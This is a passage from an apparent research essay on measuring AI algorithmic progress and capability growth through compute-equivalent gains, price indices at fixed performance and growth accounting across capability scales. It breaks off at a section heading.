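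Algorithmic efficiency, $A$, therefore rose 44-fold in seven years, doubling every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also estimated the growth of effective compute, $A \times T$, where $T$ is training compute and $A$ is 1 for some reference method. Effective compute for the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. $T$ grew 300,000-fold, so efficiency contributed the remaining factor of 25.

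A compute-equivalent gain is the extra compute that the old method would need to match an improvement. It is useful for comparing improvements that help with different tasks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) uses it to compare post-training enhancements, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Most of these enhancements helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some helped more than a 20-fold increase would have. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

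### Why relabelling capability changes nothing

Let $Y$ be capability on some scale, and suppose that it depends only on effective compute:

$$Y = \varphi(A\,T)$$

Here $\varphi$ is any increasing function. Suppose that an old method with efficiency $A_0$ and compute $T_0$ produces exactly as capable a model as a new method with efficiency $A_1$ and compute $T_1$. An increasing function never takes the same value twice, so the two models must have the same effective compute, $A_0T_0 = A_1T_1$. Therefore

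$$\frac{A_1}{A_0} = \frac{T_0}{T_1}$$

Relabeling capability as $Z = h(Y)$, where $h$ is also increasing, does not change the ratio $T_0/T_1$. Two models tie on the new scale exactly when they tied on the old one, so the same pairs of models match, with the same amounts of compute. On a chart of compute against time, the curves that connect equally capable models stay where they are, and only their capability values change.

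Suppose a model needed $10^{24}$ operations to score 80% on a test last year and needs $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ this year. Efficiency rose fourfold. Restating the score as log-odds of 1.39 or squaring it doesn't change that result, so an ordinal scale is enough.

Growth rates give the same result. Because compute and algorithms affect $Y$ only through their product, they have the same elasticity, $\varepsilon_Y$, and

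$$g_Y = \varepsilon_Y\,(g_A + g_T)$$

The output residual, $g_Y - \varepsilon_Y g_T$, is therefore $\varepsilon_Y g_A$, and dividing it by the elasticity $\varepsilon_Y$ gives $g_A$. Changing the scale to $Z$ multiplies both the residual and the elasticity by $h'(Y)\,Y/h(Y)$, so their ratio is still $g_A$.

The shared elasticity also lets Cunningham and colleagues use studies that varied only compute to infer how much algorithmic improvements raise capability.

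The proof covers any relabelling of a single index, but not a switch to an index that ranks models differently. For example, training a model to reason leaves its pretraining loss unchanged, so the compute-equivalent gain on that index is 1x. On difficult science and mathematics benchmarks, Epoch AI lists an estimated gain of about 10x for early reasoning models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on using compute in regulation, points out that any definition of effective compute has to specify a reference measure of performance and the prompting techniques allowed in the test.

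### Older versions of the idea

Economists have long had to compare technologies whose outputs lack a natural unit. Caves, Christensen and Diewert (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Index Numbers*, developed Malmquist indices for such comparisons. The input-based version measures how far a firm could shrink all its inputs and still produce the same output with another firm's technology. If compute is the only input, the index is $T_0/T_1$.

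According to *Biased Technical Change and the Malmquist Productivity Index*, Malmquist indices need neither prices nor the assumption that firms minimise costs. Both features suit AI, where capability has no market price of its own. But the result can depend on which firm's technology is the reference. Caves and colleagues showed that, for one flexible class of production functions, a standard index equals the mean of two Malmquist indices, each using a different firm's technology as the reference.

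O'Donnell (2009) objects that a productivity index should be an output index divided by an input index, and that the Malmquist productivity index is not. The same objection applies to compute-equivalent units. A fourfold gain measures how much compute the new method saves, but not how much more capable a model becomes if the developer uses the saved compute for training.

Money-metric utility applies the same approach to consumers. Satisfaction has no unit, so economists replace it with the amount of money a person would need, at fixed reference prices, to be equally well off. Assigning different numbers to satisfaction levels, while keeping their order, doesn't change that amount, but choosing different reference prices can.

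### An estimate from the latent index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies the idea to its latent index of capability, using the equation

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here $C$ is a model's capability and $F$ its training compute. The slope $k$ is the capability that a 2.7-fold increase in compute adds, and $b$ represents the quality of the algorithms and data. The calculation has three steps:

1. Within a family of models trained in the same way, $b$ is constant, so the slope of capability against $\ln F$ gives $k$. The average for Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families, with four models each, is 0.168.
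2. Subtracting $k \ln F$ from the capability of each frontier model gives its $b$, which rose by 0.297 a year.
3. To keep $C$ constant while $b$ rises by 0.297, $\ln F$ has to fall by 0.297/0.168 = 1.77. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of $e^{1.77}$, or about 6, every year.

The result does not depend on the index's zero or unit, as the proof requires. On today's ECI, where one old unit is about 24 points, $k$ becomes 4.0 and $b$ rises by 7.1 points a year, but their ratio is the same. A nonlinear relabelling of the scale would turn the straight line into a curve. The saving would be the same in principle, but the analyst would need a different equation to find it.

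As with the estimate based on time horizons, the weak point is the slope, here $k$.

| Models used to estimate $k$ | $k$ | Fall in compute needed per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5x | 2–10x |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 1–10x |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 7–50x |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 2.7x | 1.1–6.5x |

A lower $k$ means that compute explains less of the growth in capability and algorithms explain more. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result, but had no strong reason to exclude it. The last row probably errs in the other direction, with a $k$ that is too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a line drawn through all of them attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute. A regression that also includes the release date gives 20x, but compute and date rose together so closely that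 it can't separate their effects reliably.

Published slopes differ even for the same index. The elasticity of 6.5 that Cunningham and colleagues use corresponds to a $k$ of about 0.27. Frontier capability rose 0.55 units a year, and the estimates above imply that compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. With a $k$ of 0.27, algorithmic progress would then be only about 1.7x a year.

The paper also tried a method that does not need $k$. It divided the scale into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide, found the first model in each band, and measured how quickly later models in the band reduced the compute required. This is the most direct use of the proof, since it requires only knowing which models are about equally capable. The results from ten bands ranged from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. The adjacent bands from 0.9 to 1.2 and from 1.2 to 1.5 gave 3x and 400x, respectively.

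Such differences are most likely noise, because each trend is based on only a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that gain over a year would give a 244-million-fold improvement in compute efficiency.

### When new methods steepen the compute curve

If capability depends only on $A \times T$, a better method shifts the curve of capability against the logarithm of compute sideways by the same distance at every capability level. A method that also makes the curve steeper saves a larger share of compute at high levels than at low ones. Relabelling capability still doesn't affect the saving at any particular level, but no single $A$ applies to all levels.

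*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested this by training LSTMs and modern transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. Reducible loss fell in proportion to $T^{-0.067}$ for the LSTMs and $T^{-0.093}$ for the transformers, so the transformers' advantage grows with scale.

| Reducible loss | Compute the transformer needs | Advantage over an LSTM | Advantage in the paper's first version |
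|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | About $10^{15}$ operations | 7.9x | 6.3x |
| 2.5 | About $3 \times 10^{16}$ operations | 29x | 26x |

The exponents imply that each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Extending such a trend to the scale of recent models produces enormous numbers. Using the paper's first version, Epoch AI reports a total gain of over 20,000x at $10^{23}$ operations. In the current version, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, their figure for 2023, and include several other inventions:

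- The switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352.
- A better balance between parameters and training data, the correction that Hoffmann and colleagues made in 2022, accounts for 3.7.
- Improvements that help equally at every scale account for 2.6.

Together they come to about 3,360x, but at $10^{16}$ operations the gain could be only 20x. A developer with a small budget would then have seen little of the progress that the largest developers saw, although both could use the same inventions.

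The large-scale figure is very uncertain. The LSTM experiments stopped below $10^{17}$ operations, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. If the loss measured at $10^{16}$ operations is held fixed, narrowing the gap between the two exponents by 25% lowers the total to 485x, and widening it by 25% raises the total to 35,860x. Careful tuning might also help LSTMs more than the experiments suggest, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time scaling LSTMs. The result is stronger evidence that the gain depends on scale than for any particular gain at $10^{22}$ operations.

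Scale dependence also makes the growth rate depend on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers that all use the same up-to-date methods, including mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. Only compute changes, and it grows every year. The compute-equivalent gain of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2x relative to ordinary transformers. Measured progress is therefore either fast or zero, even though no new methods are invented.

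The division of credit between compute and algorithms becomes ambiguous too. Take the step from an LSTM trained with $10^{16}$ operations to a transformer trained with $10^{22}$, and measure progress by the fall in the logarithm of reducible loss. With the published curves, the shares depend on which change comes first:

| Order | Share of algorithms | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| New method, then more compute | 12% | 88% |
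| More compute, then new method | 37% | 63% |

The order matters because the two curves have different slopes. Part of the improvement requires both changes, and growth accounting has no rule for assigning that part. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their method. If progress is larger at larger scales, algorithms and compute no longer have the same elasticity, and scaling studies measure only the elasticity for compute.

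Gains from separate inventions may not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues undid four improvements to the transformer one at a time, and the individual gains multiplied to 3.55x. When they undid all four together, the measured gain was only 1.33x. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it. Multiplying the gains from individual inventions can therefore overstate total progress, in this case by a factor of about 2.7.

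### When the old method can never catch up

A compute-equivalent gain is finite only if the old method can match the new method's performance with enough compute. If the old method levels off below that performance, the gain is infinite or undefined.

The problem begins well before that point. Suppose an old method scores 50% on a test, and every fourfold increase in compute halves the gap between its score and a ceiling of 80%. A new method uses the same compute that the old one needed to score 50%.

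| Score of the new method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 70% | 9x |
| 79% | 900x |
| 79.9% | 90,000x |
| 80% or more | Undefined |

Less than one percentage point separates a gain of 900x from one of 90,000x, and that could easily be measurement error.

The AlexNet result shows a milder form of this. AlexNet reached its final accuracy of 79.1% after 90 passes through the training images, but it had already reached 78.8% after 62. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if its creators had stopped there, the efficiency gain would have been 30x instead of 44x. Lowering the reference level by 0.3 percentage points would therefore have reduced the measured gain by almost a third.

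Some abilities have no equivalent in compute. For example, a model that can browse the web can look up this morning's news, but no amount of training on older text would let a model without a browser know it. Hernandez and Brown saw this limit in their own measure and thought new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they observed.

### What current estimates hold fixed

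Published rates of algorithmic progress look like competing answers to the same question, but they keep different things constant.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed | Level held fixed | Methods covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7x a year | AlexNet's accuracy | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 |
| Ho and colleagues | About 3x a year | Prediction of standard texts | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
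| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x a year | Loss at a rising scale of compute, with LSTMs as the reference | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 7.5x over about two and a half years | MMLU-Pro score | Progress shared by all developers |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x a year | Latent capability | Mostly pretraining, without distilled models |
| Catch-up estimate | 16x to 60x a year | Score on a benchmark index | Any later model, 2023–2025 |
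| Anson Ho's best guess | 10x a year (80% range 2–50x) | Capability in general | All training |

Cunningham and colleagues base their assumed yearly tripling on the 3x estimate from Ho and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a single 2024 study for a range of 2x to 6x a year, and this range is close to the original 95% interval of Ho and colleagues. Using updated data, Epoch AI now gives that interval as 1.5x to 64x, with the same central estimate. The narrower range makes the rate look better established than it is.

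The catch-up estimate is so much higher partly because it uses the later model that reaches a given score with the least training compute, however that model was made. This includes models made by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 3% of its training compute. The apparent 33-fold gain excludes the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not exist. Training both models took 3% more compute than training BERT alone.

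A catch-up rate is therefore the right number for estimating how soon a smaller developer can match today's best model, but not how far the frontier would advance if its compute stopped growing. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability level, but doesn't by itself let a developer go beyond the model it learns from.

Differences between developers can also exaggerate catch-up. Mertens and colleagues found that developers differed by up to 61x in the compute they needed for a given capability. If an inefficient developer reaches a level first, the next efficient developer to reach it will seem to have made a breakthrough, even if its methods are no newer. The estimates also depend on the method of averaging. The 16x is the median over several score levels, while the 60x is a weighted average that includes one level at which the compute needed fell 30,000-fold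 a year.

Anson Ho's 10x estimate is a judgement about all of training, not a calculation, and Ho warns that it might change from day to day. It is higher than the pretraining estimates because Ho tries to include post-training and better data. A wide range seems right, since the studies disagree for good reasons and few cover what frontier developers now do most.

These differences strongly affect forecasts. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated whether AI research could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human researchers. Research kept accelerating in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than learning all the other inputs combined.

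Tadepalli, however, uses "effective compute" to mean the compute available for running AI researchers, multiplied by how much research each unit of that compute produces. A method that halves the compute needed to train a model may not halve the compute needed to run it, so using a training estimate in this calculation requires a further assumption.

### Matching GPT-2 seven years later

OpenAI's GPT-2 allows an unusually long comparison at a fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to reach its pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019, when it was released, and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Training compute fell by the same factor only if the hardware, and how fully the software used it, stayed the same.

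The dollar cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen at a similar rate. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose small open-source project nanochat beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests with a training run that cost about $73. Training GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000, so the cost fell about 600-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a rough guess at what the 600 consists of:

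| Source | Factor | Reduces the number of operations? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | No |
| Software that uses the hardware better | 2.5x | No |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x | Yes |
| Better training data | 8x | Yes |

If this is about right, the number of operations fell 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year. Better learning algorithms, which are what people usually mean by "algorithms", account for only 1.26-fold a year. The annual rate for the same achievement can therefore be 2.5-fold, 1.7-fold or 1.26-fold, depending on whether the analyst counts dollars, operations or only learning algorithms.

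The gap between time and operations seems to have been small recently. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* examined the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Between 2024 and 2026, changes that did not reduce the number of operations accounted for only about a 1.1-fold improvement. But the contest started from code that was already highly optimised, so this result doesn't apply to the years just after GPT-2.

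Holding capability fixed at GPT-2's 2019 level makes the measurement clean but limits its use. If the most important inventions save more compute at larger scales, the measurement understates their effect on much larger models. Data filtered to teach the reasoning and knowledge in Karpathy's 22 tests may also help less with other abilities.

### Post-training and inference compute

Any training compute that the analyst misses looks like algorithmic progress, as with the hidden compute in chess software. This matters more now that developers put so much effort into post-training, especially reinforcement learning for reasoning. They rarely publish how much compute it takes. If post-training doubled a model's training compute and the analyst counted only pretraining, they would overestimate the model's efficiency by a factor of two.

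Epoch AI says that none of the existing estimates fully captures progress in post-training. The only yearly rate it found for post-training was 3x, an informal estimate that Anthropic published without explanation. Text that one model generates to train another causes a similar problem, since published figures usually leave out the compute used to produce it.

Inference compute, which a model uses to answer questions after training, raises a different difficulty. Suppose capability depends on training compute $T$ and on inference compute per question, $I$:

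$$Y = \varphi(A\,T\,I^{s})$$

Here $s$ measures how well inference can replace training. If $s$ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in inference does as much as a tenfold increase in training. An analyst who ignores inference will measure efficiency growth as

$$g_A + s\,g_I$$

With $s$ at 0.5, letting a model think ten times as long would look like a 3.2-fold improvement in algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues note that the tenfold gain from early reasoning models came with substantially higher inference costs. At this value of $s$, thinking a hundred times as long would account for the whole gain. Learning to use long reasoning productively was a real advance, but a single multiple of training compute can't separate the method's contribution from the effect of running the model for longer.

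Measured efficiency can also be too low. A developer that expects heavy use may train a small model on far more data than would minimise training compute, because a small model is cheaper to run. This lowers measured efficiency even if it reduces the total cost of training and use. Comparing models at equal inference compute would help with both problems, but most benchmark scores are published without the amount of inference compute used.

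The usual figures also leave out compute spent on research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with experiments taking most of the rest. In these units, a method that halves training compute doubles efficiency, even if discovering it took years of large experiments.

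## Prices and economic value at fixed performance

Another way to give a capability scale meaningful units is to tie it to an outcome that already has them, such as years of schooling or dollars. Education researchers have done this with test scores. The most developed version for AI uses the falling price of a fixed level of performance, and yields an estimate that AI output grows by more than 2,000% a year.

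### Test scores in years of schooling

Bond and Lang showed that relabelling reading scores could make a racial gap grow or nearly vanish, and they later looked for a less arbitrary scale. They used a survey that followed American children into adulthood and recorded how much education 3,853 of them completed. In each grade, they replaced every test score with the average education that children with that score eventually completed.

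They illustrate the idea with two invented children. Suppose that children who score 10, 11, 12 and 13 on a test later complete 11, 11.1, 11.3 and 12 years of education. Sally scores 12 and Billy scores 10. A year later, Sally scores 13 and Billy 12. Sally's lead has shrunk from two points to one, but in predicted schooling it has grown from 0.3 years to 0.7.

Noisy tests cause a complication. If luck strongly affects a test, its scores predict little about later education, so the new scores all lie close to the average. That is sensible for one child, whose low score may just reflect a bad day. But luck mostly averages out over a large group, so the gap between two groups comes out too small. Kindergarten tests are especially noisy, so their gaps shrink most, and the gap then seems to grow as children get older and the tests improve. Bond and Lang used the children's results on earlier tests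 to estimate this shrinkage and undo it. The paper's 2013 draft gives these gaps between Black and white children in predicted years of education:

| Test | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.55 in kindergarten, 0.67 in third grade | 1.24 in kindergarten, 0.89 in seventh grade |
| Reading | 0.20 in kindergarten, 0.60 in third grade | 0.64 in kindergarten, 0.68 in seventh grade |

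The corrected gaps show no clear growth, and the fall in maths is within the margin of error. Replacing years of education with the average log earnings of people with that much education gave the same pattern.

The new scale has equal intervals for predicted schooling, but not necessarily for anything else. Its scores also reflect whatever usually happens to children after the test. If weak readers tend to end up in worse schools, a low kindergarten score already factors in the harm from those schools, so the gap between weak and strong readers can stay constant on this scale while the difference in their actual skills widens.

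### The Bank of Canada index

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimated the output of the American AI industry. They started with the electricity used by data centres, worked out how many hours each type of chip had run, and valued those hours at rental rates.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI compute | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
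| Compute, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |

Spending grew by over 140% a year. Compute grew faster, by over 200% a year, because newer chips provide more compute per dollar. Neither figure accounts for improvements in the models. AI companies reveal little about how they divide their compute, so Korinek and McKelvey assumed that half goes to inference and half to training and research, then adjusted each half for quality.

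For inference in 2024, the calculation goes like this:

1. Spending grew 2.45-fold.
2. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, the price per token of the cheapest model in a given band of benchmark performance fell about 35-fold a year.
3. Models' answers to benchmark questions grew about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer fell only 35 / 2.2 ≈ 16-fold.
4. If each dollar buys 16 times as much and buyers spend 2.45 times as many dollars, output grows 39-fold, or 3,798%.

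For training, they multiplied the 3.12-fold growth in compute by about 2.83, based on Ho and colleagues' estimate of pretraining progress, to get 8.8-fold growth, an increase of 782%. The training calculation starts from compute instead of spending because the estimate of algorithmic progress leaves out cheaper hardware, whereas the fall in inference prices already includes it.

The average of 3,798% and 782% is 2,290%, the published growth of quality-adjusted output in 2024. The figure for 2025 is 2,271%.

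The method of averaging matters when prices change this fast. A simple average values both kinds of output at 2023 prices, which gives 23.9-fold growth. At 2024 prices, growth would be only 14.4-fold, because inference, the faster-growing half, had become much cheaper relative to training. A Fisher index, which American statisticians use for GDP, takes the geometric mean of the two and would give 18.5-fold growth, or about 1,750%. Korinek and McKelvey use a Fisher index for a broader measure called "AI GDP", but not for this one.

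If output at a given quality is proportional to compute, their figures also imply a residual 12.5-fold gain in inference (39 divided by 3.12) that compute does not explain. On a log scale, compute accounts for 31% of the growth in inference and 52% of the growth in training. The training residual is the estimate that went into the calculation, so it adds no new evidence about algorithms. The inference residual comes from new data but includes any change in profit margins, which Korinek and McKelvey assume stayed roughly stable.

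### What a fixed-performance price leaves open

An analyst pricing a given level of performance needs to know only which models reach it. As with compute-equivalent units, an ordinal capability scale is therefore enough, and the price itself is on a ratio scale.

The measured rate of price decline still depends heavily on the choice of benchmark and threshold. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens models used by token prices at the time. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 1.7-fold a year for the lowest band of scores and 31-fold a year for the highest. They suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may have helped more at high levels. Costs also have more room to fall at a level that only one or two expensive models have reached.

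Prices can also fall without technical progress. Gundlach and colleagues found a sudden price drop in the 40% to 60% band that did not occur for open-weight models, which suggests that competition had cut the margins on closed models. Anyone with enough chips can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Using only open-weight models and removing the fall in hardware prices leaves algorithmic progress of about 3x a year. Tadepalli estimates this component at 3.22x for GPQA Diamond, with a 90% interval from 1.54x to 6.75x.

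Even a large fall in the price of a given level of performance also adds little value for buyers if few of them still buy it. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of GPT-4-level performance had fallen 1,000-fold in two years. But the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token showed no such fall during 2025, because they kept switching to better models. None of the ten most-used models in December 2025 had existed in February.

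The cheapest model in a performance band may not be a good substitute for the others. Open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same benchmark score, yet they handled only about a quarter of the tokens in December 2025. Buyers may care about abilities that the benchmarks don't measure, or about privacy, support and reputation.

A fixed-performance price can't measure the value of a new ability. In Korinek and McKelvey's index, a new performance band enters the month after its first model appears, so the index counts only later price cuts. Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues report that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks has risen 3- to 18-fold a year.

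### How fast prices have fallen

The oldest estimates of the price decline are the highest. Epoch AI found that the price per token of reaching a given score on six benchmarks fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. It treats the earlier estimate as weak evidence, partly because that estimate ignored the long answers of reasoning models. For example, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million for the same score that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about 3-fold in eight months, or about 5-fold a year.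 Even this may overstate progress, because small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

If inference prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year instead of 16-fold, the Bank of Canada calculation would give growth of about 950% to 1,570%. That is still very fast, but the published figure depends heavily on one price series.

The lowest estimate comes from a different method. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a hedonic index, which estimates by regression how the price of a given quality changes across all the models on sale. On this index, the price per token at constant capability fell by 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40%, between January 2025 and July 2026. A matched-model index, which follows each model's own price over time, fell by only 0.07 a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models for software in its consumer price index. Matched-model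 indexes miss most of the progress in AI because developers usually release a better model at a similar price instead of cutting the price of the old one.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early estimate | 9x to 900x | Price per token at chosen benchmark scores |
| Korinek and McKelvey | 16x | Cheapest model in each performance band, adjusted for longer answers |
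| Gundlach and colleagues | 5x to 10x | Cost of running a benchmark, April 2024 to November 2025 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 5x to 10x | Rough estimate for a given capability |
| Zhu | 1.7x | Price per token across all levels of capability, January 2025 to July 2026 |

Part of the difference arises because Zhu measures the whole market instead of only its cheapest models. But even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than earlier studies had found, so the decline may have slowed. The index did not fall between January and July 2026, although the margin of error is wide enough that a moderate decline is possible. Zhu also could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen.

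A hedonic index loses the main advantage of a fixed-performance price, because its regression uses the size of the gaps between models. When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed (the correlation was 0.998), but the estimated annual fall in log price shrank by 0.40 under one treatment of measurement error and by 0.51 under another. These changes are large relative to Zhu's estimates, which range from 0.34 to 0.89. This is unusually direct evidence that two capability scales can rank models almost identically and still give very different growth rates.

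### Money as the output

The case for measuring AI output in money is strong. Dollars have a true zero, and market prices can weight different skills, as they weight different goods in national accounts. Dollar values are also closer than exam scores to what most people want to know about AI's effect on the economy.

Revenue is a poor measure of capability because it depends on price as well as quantity. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a provider cuts its price for a model by 1%, customers buy slightly more than 1% more tokens in the short run, so revenue hardly changes. Because customers can easily switch between providers, total demand would probably rise by less if all providers cut their prices, and revenue could even fall. If developers passed a tenfold gain in efficiency on to customers as lower prices, growth accounting based on revenue might show no progress.

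Revenue can also rise without any improvement in the models. Companies may take time to adopt a tool that was already good enough, and a developer with enough investor funding can attract customers by selling below cost. Free use brings in no revenue. Korinek and McKelvey's method includes free use because it starts from compute, but it weights every token equally, regardless of its value to the user.

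Willingness to pay includes the value users get beyond the price. *What AI is actually worth*, a blog post, reports an estimate by Stanford researchers that Americans got $97 billion of value from generative AI in 2024, compared with the companies' US revenue of about $7 billion. The researchers later raised their estimate to $172 billion. The post argues that the number is probably five to ten times too high, given how people behave when money is at stake. Even a tenth of $97 billion would be more than the revenue. But total willingness to pay also grows when more people use the same models, so it doesn't measure capability alone either.

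Prices are a poor anchor for individual capability levels, whereas schooling worked as an anchor for test scores. In Demirer and colleagues' data, one more point on a benchmark index was associated with a 3.9% higher price, but the index alone explained only 10% of the variation in log prices. The price of a fixed capability level also changes over time, as when GPT-4-level performance became 1,000 times cheaper.

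Money is the least arbitrary measure of output for questions about the AI industry or the wider economy, but not for questions about what models can do. Economic value and capability can differ greatly. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality improvements had passed directly into final output, they would have added about 2 percentage points to US GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. They call this an upper bound because nobody knows how much of a gain on benchmarks turns into economic value.

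## The same models accounted for on several scales

Scoring the same models on every candidate index is the clearest way to compare the indices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025) are a convenient pair because Epoch AI fixes the ECI scale by setting them at 130 and 150. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) adds a second period. How fast capability grew, and whether it sped up, depend heavily on the scale. Compute's share of the growth depends on an elasticity that nobody knows well, not on the scale.

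### From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5

GPT-5 came out 413 days, or 1.13 years, after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the table, growth per year is again the change in the natural logarithm.

| Scale | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Ratio | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's ECI | 130 | 150 | 1.15 | 0.13 |
| The index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.81 | 2.65 | 1.46 | 0.34 |
| Time horizon predicted from the index | 8 minutes | 181 minutes | 22 | 2.7 |
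| Effective compute | 1 | 150 | 150 | 4.4 |
| $e^{\text{ECI}}$ | $e^{130}$ | $e^{150}$ | 485 million | 17.7 |

Every row describes the same step of 0.84 units on the 2025 index. The growth rates in the first two rows, 13% and 34% a year, differ only because zero on the 2025 index corresponds to about 87 on today's scale.

The other rows multiply the step by a constant and then exponentiate the result. For the horizon, the constant is 3.69, from the conversion that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted to METR's data. For effective compute, it is 1/0.168, where 0.168 is the average slope $k$ of capability against the logarithm of compute in three Llama families. The slopes of the individual families range from 0.12, which gives 1,100 times the effective compute, to 0.20, which gives 67 times.

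The estimate of 22-fold growth in the horizon may be slightly too high. When the index launched, Epoch AI estimated that the horizon doubled with about every 5 ECI points, so 20 points would mean four doublings, or 16-fold growth. METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 137 minutes rather than 181, and 137 minutes is 17 times the 8 minutes predicted for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The two versions of the index may also use different settings of GPT-5. The 2025 paper's score of 2.65 is for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, but according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the launch score of 150 was for GPT-5 at medium effort. If medium effort had scored 0.1 lower on the 2025 index, growth on that index would be 30% a year instead of 34%, the horizon would have grown 15-fold, and effective compute would have grown about 80-fold.

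Using the two anchors to convert the 2025 scores of the 15 other models in the paper's list gives values within 2.3 points of Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, and usually within one. The two versions are therefore nearly the same scale with a different zero and unit. This check can't rule out a small mismatch, because lowering GPT-5's score by 0.1 would fit the other models almost as well.

### Compute's share of the step

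Growth accounting also needs the growth of training compute, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish for these models. As an illustration, suppose compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the long-run range of 4- to 5-fold that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Over 413 days, that adds 1.70 to its natural logarithm. With $k$ at 0.168, the accounting looks like this:

| Output | Growth | Effect of one unit of ln(compute) | Contribution of compute | Residual | Compute's share |
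|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI points | 20 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 13.2 | 34% |
| Logarithm of the ECI | 0.143 | 0.029 on average | 0.049 | 0.094 | 34% |
| Units of the 2025 index | 0.84 | 0.168 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 34% |
| Logarithm of the horizon | 3.10 | 0.62 | 1.05 | 2.05 | 34% |
| Logarithm of effective compute | 5.0 | 1 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 34% |

The residual ranges from 0.094 to 13.2, but compute's share is the same in every row because each row measures compute's effect and output on the same scale. If an analyst instead used the horizon elasticity of 0.45 from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, compute's share in the fourth row would fall to 25%.

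The slope has a much larger effect on the answer than the scale. Here is the same step of 20 ECI points with four published slopes:

| Source of the slope | ECI points per unit of ln(compute) | Compute's share | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 2.9 | 24% | 108x a year |
| Average of three Llama families | 4.0 | 34% | 19x a year |
| Llama 2 | 4.8 | 40% | 9x a year |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 6.5 | 55% | 3.4x a year |

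The estimates of algorithmic progress therefore differ by a factor of 30 even in units of compute. The unknown growth of compute adds to the uncertainty. If GPT-5 used no more training compute than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, algorithms would account for the entire capability gain between the two models.

### From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5

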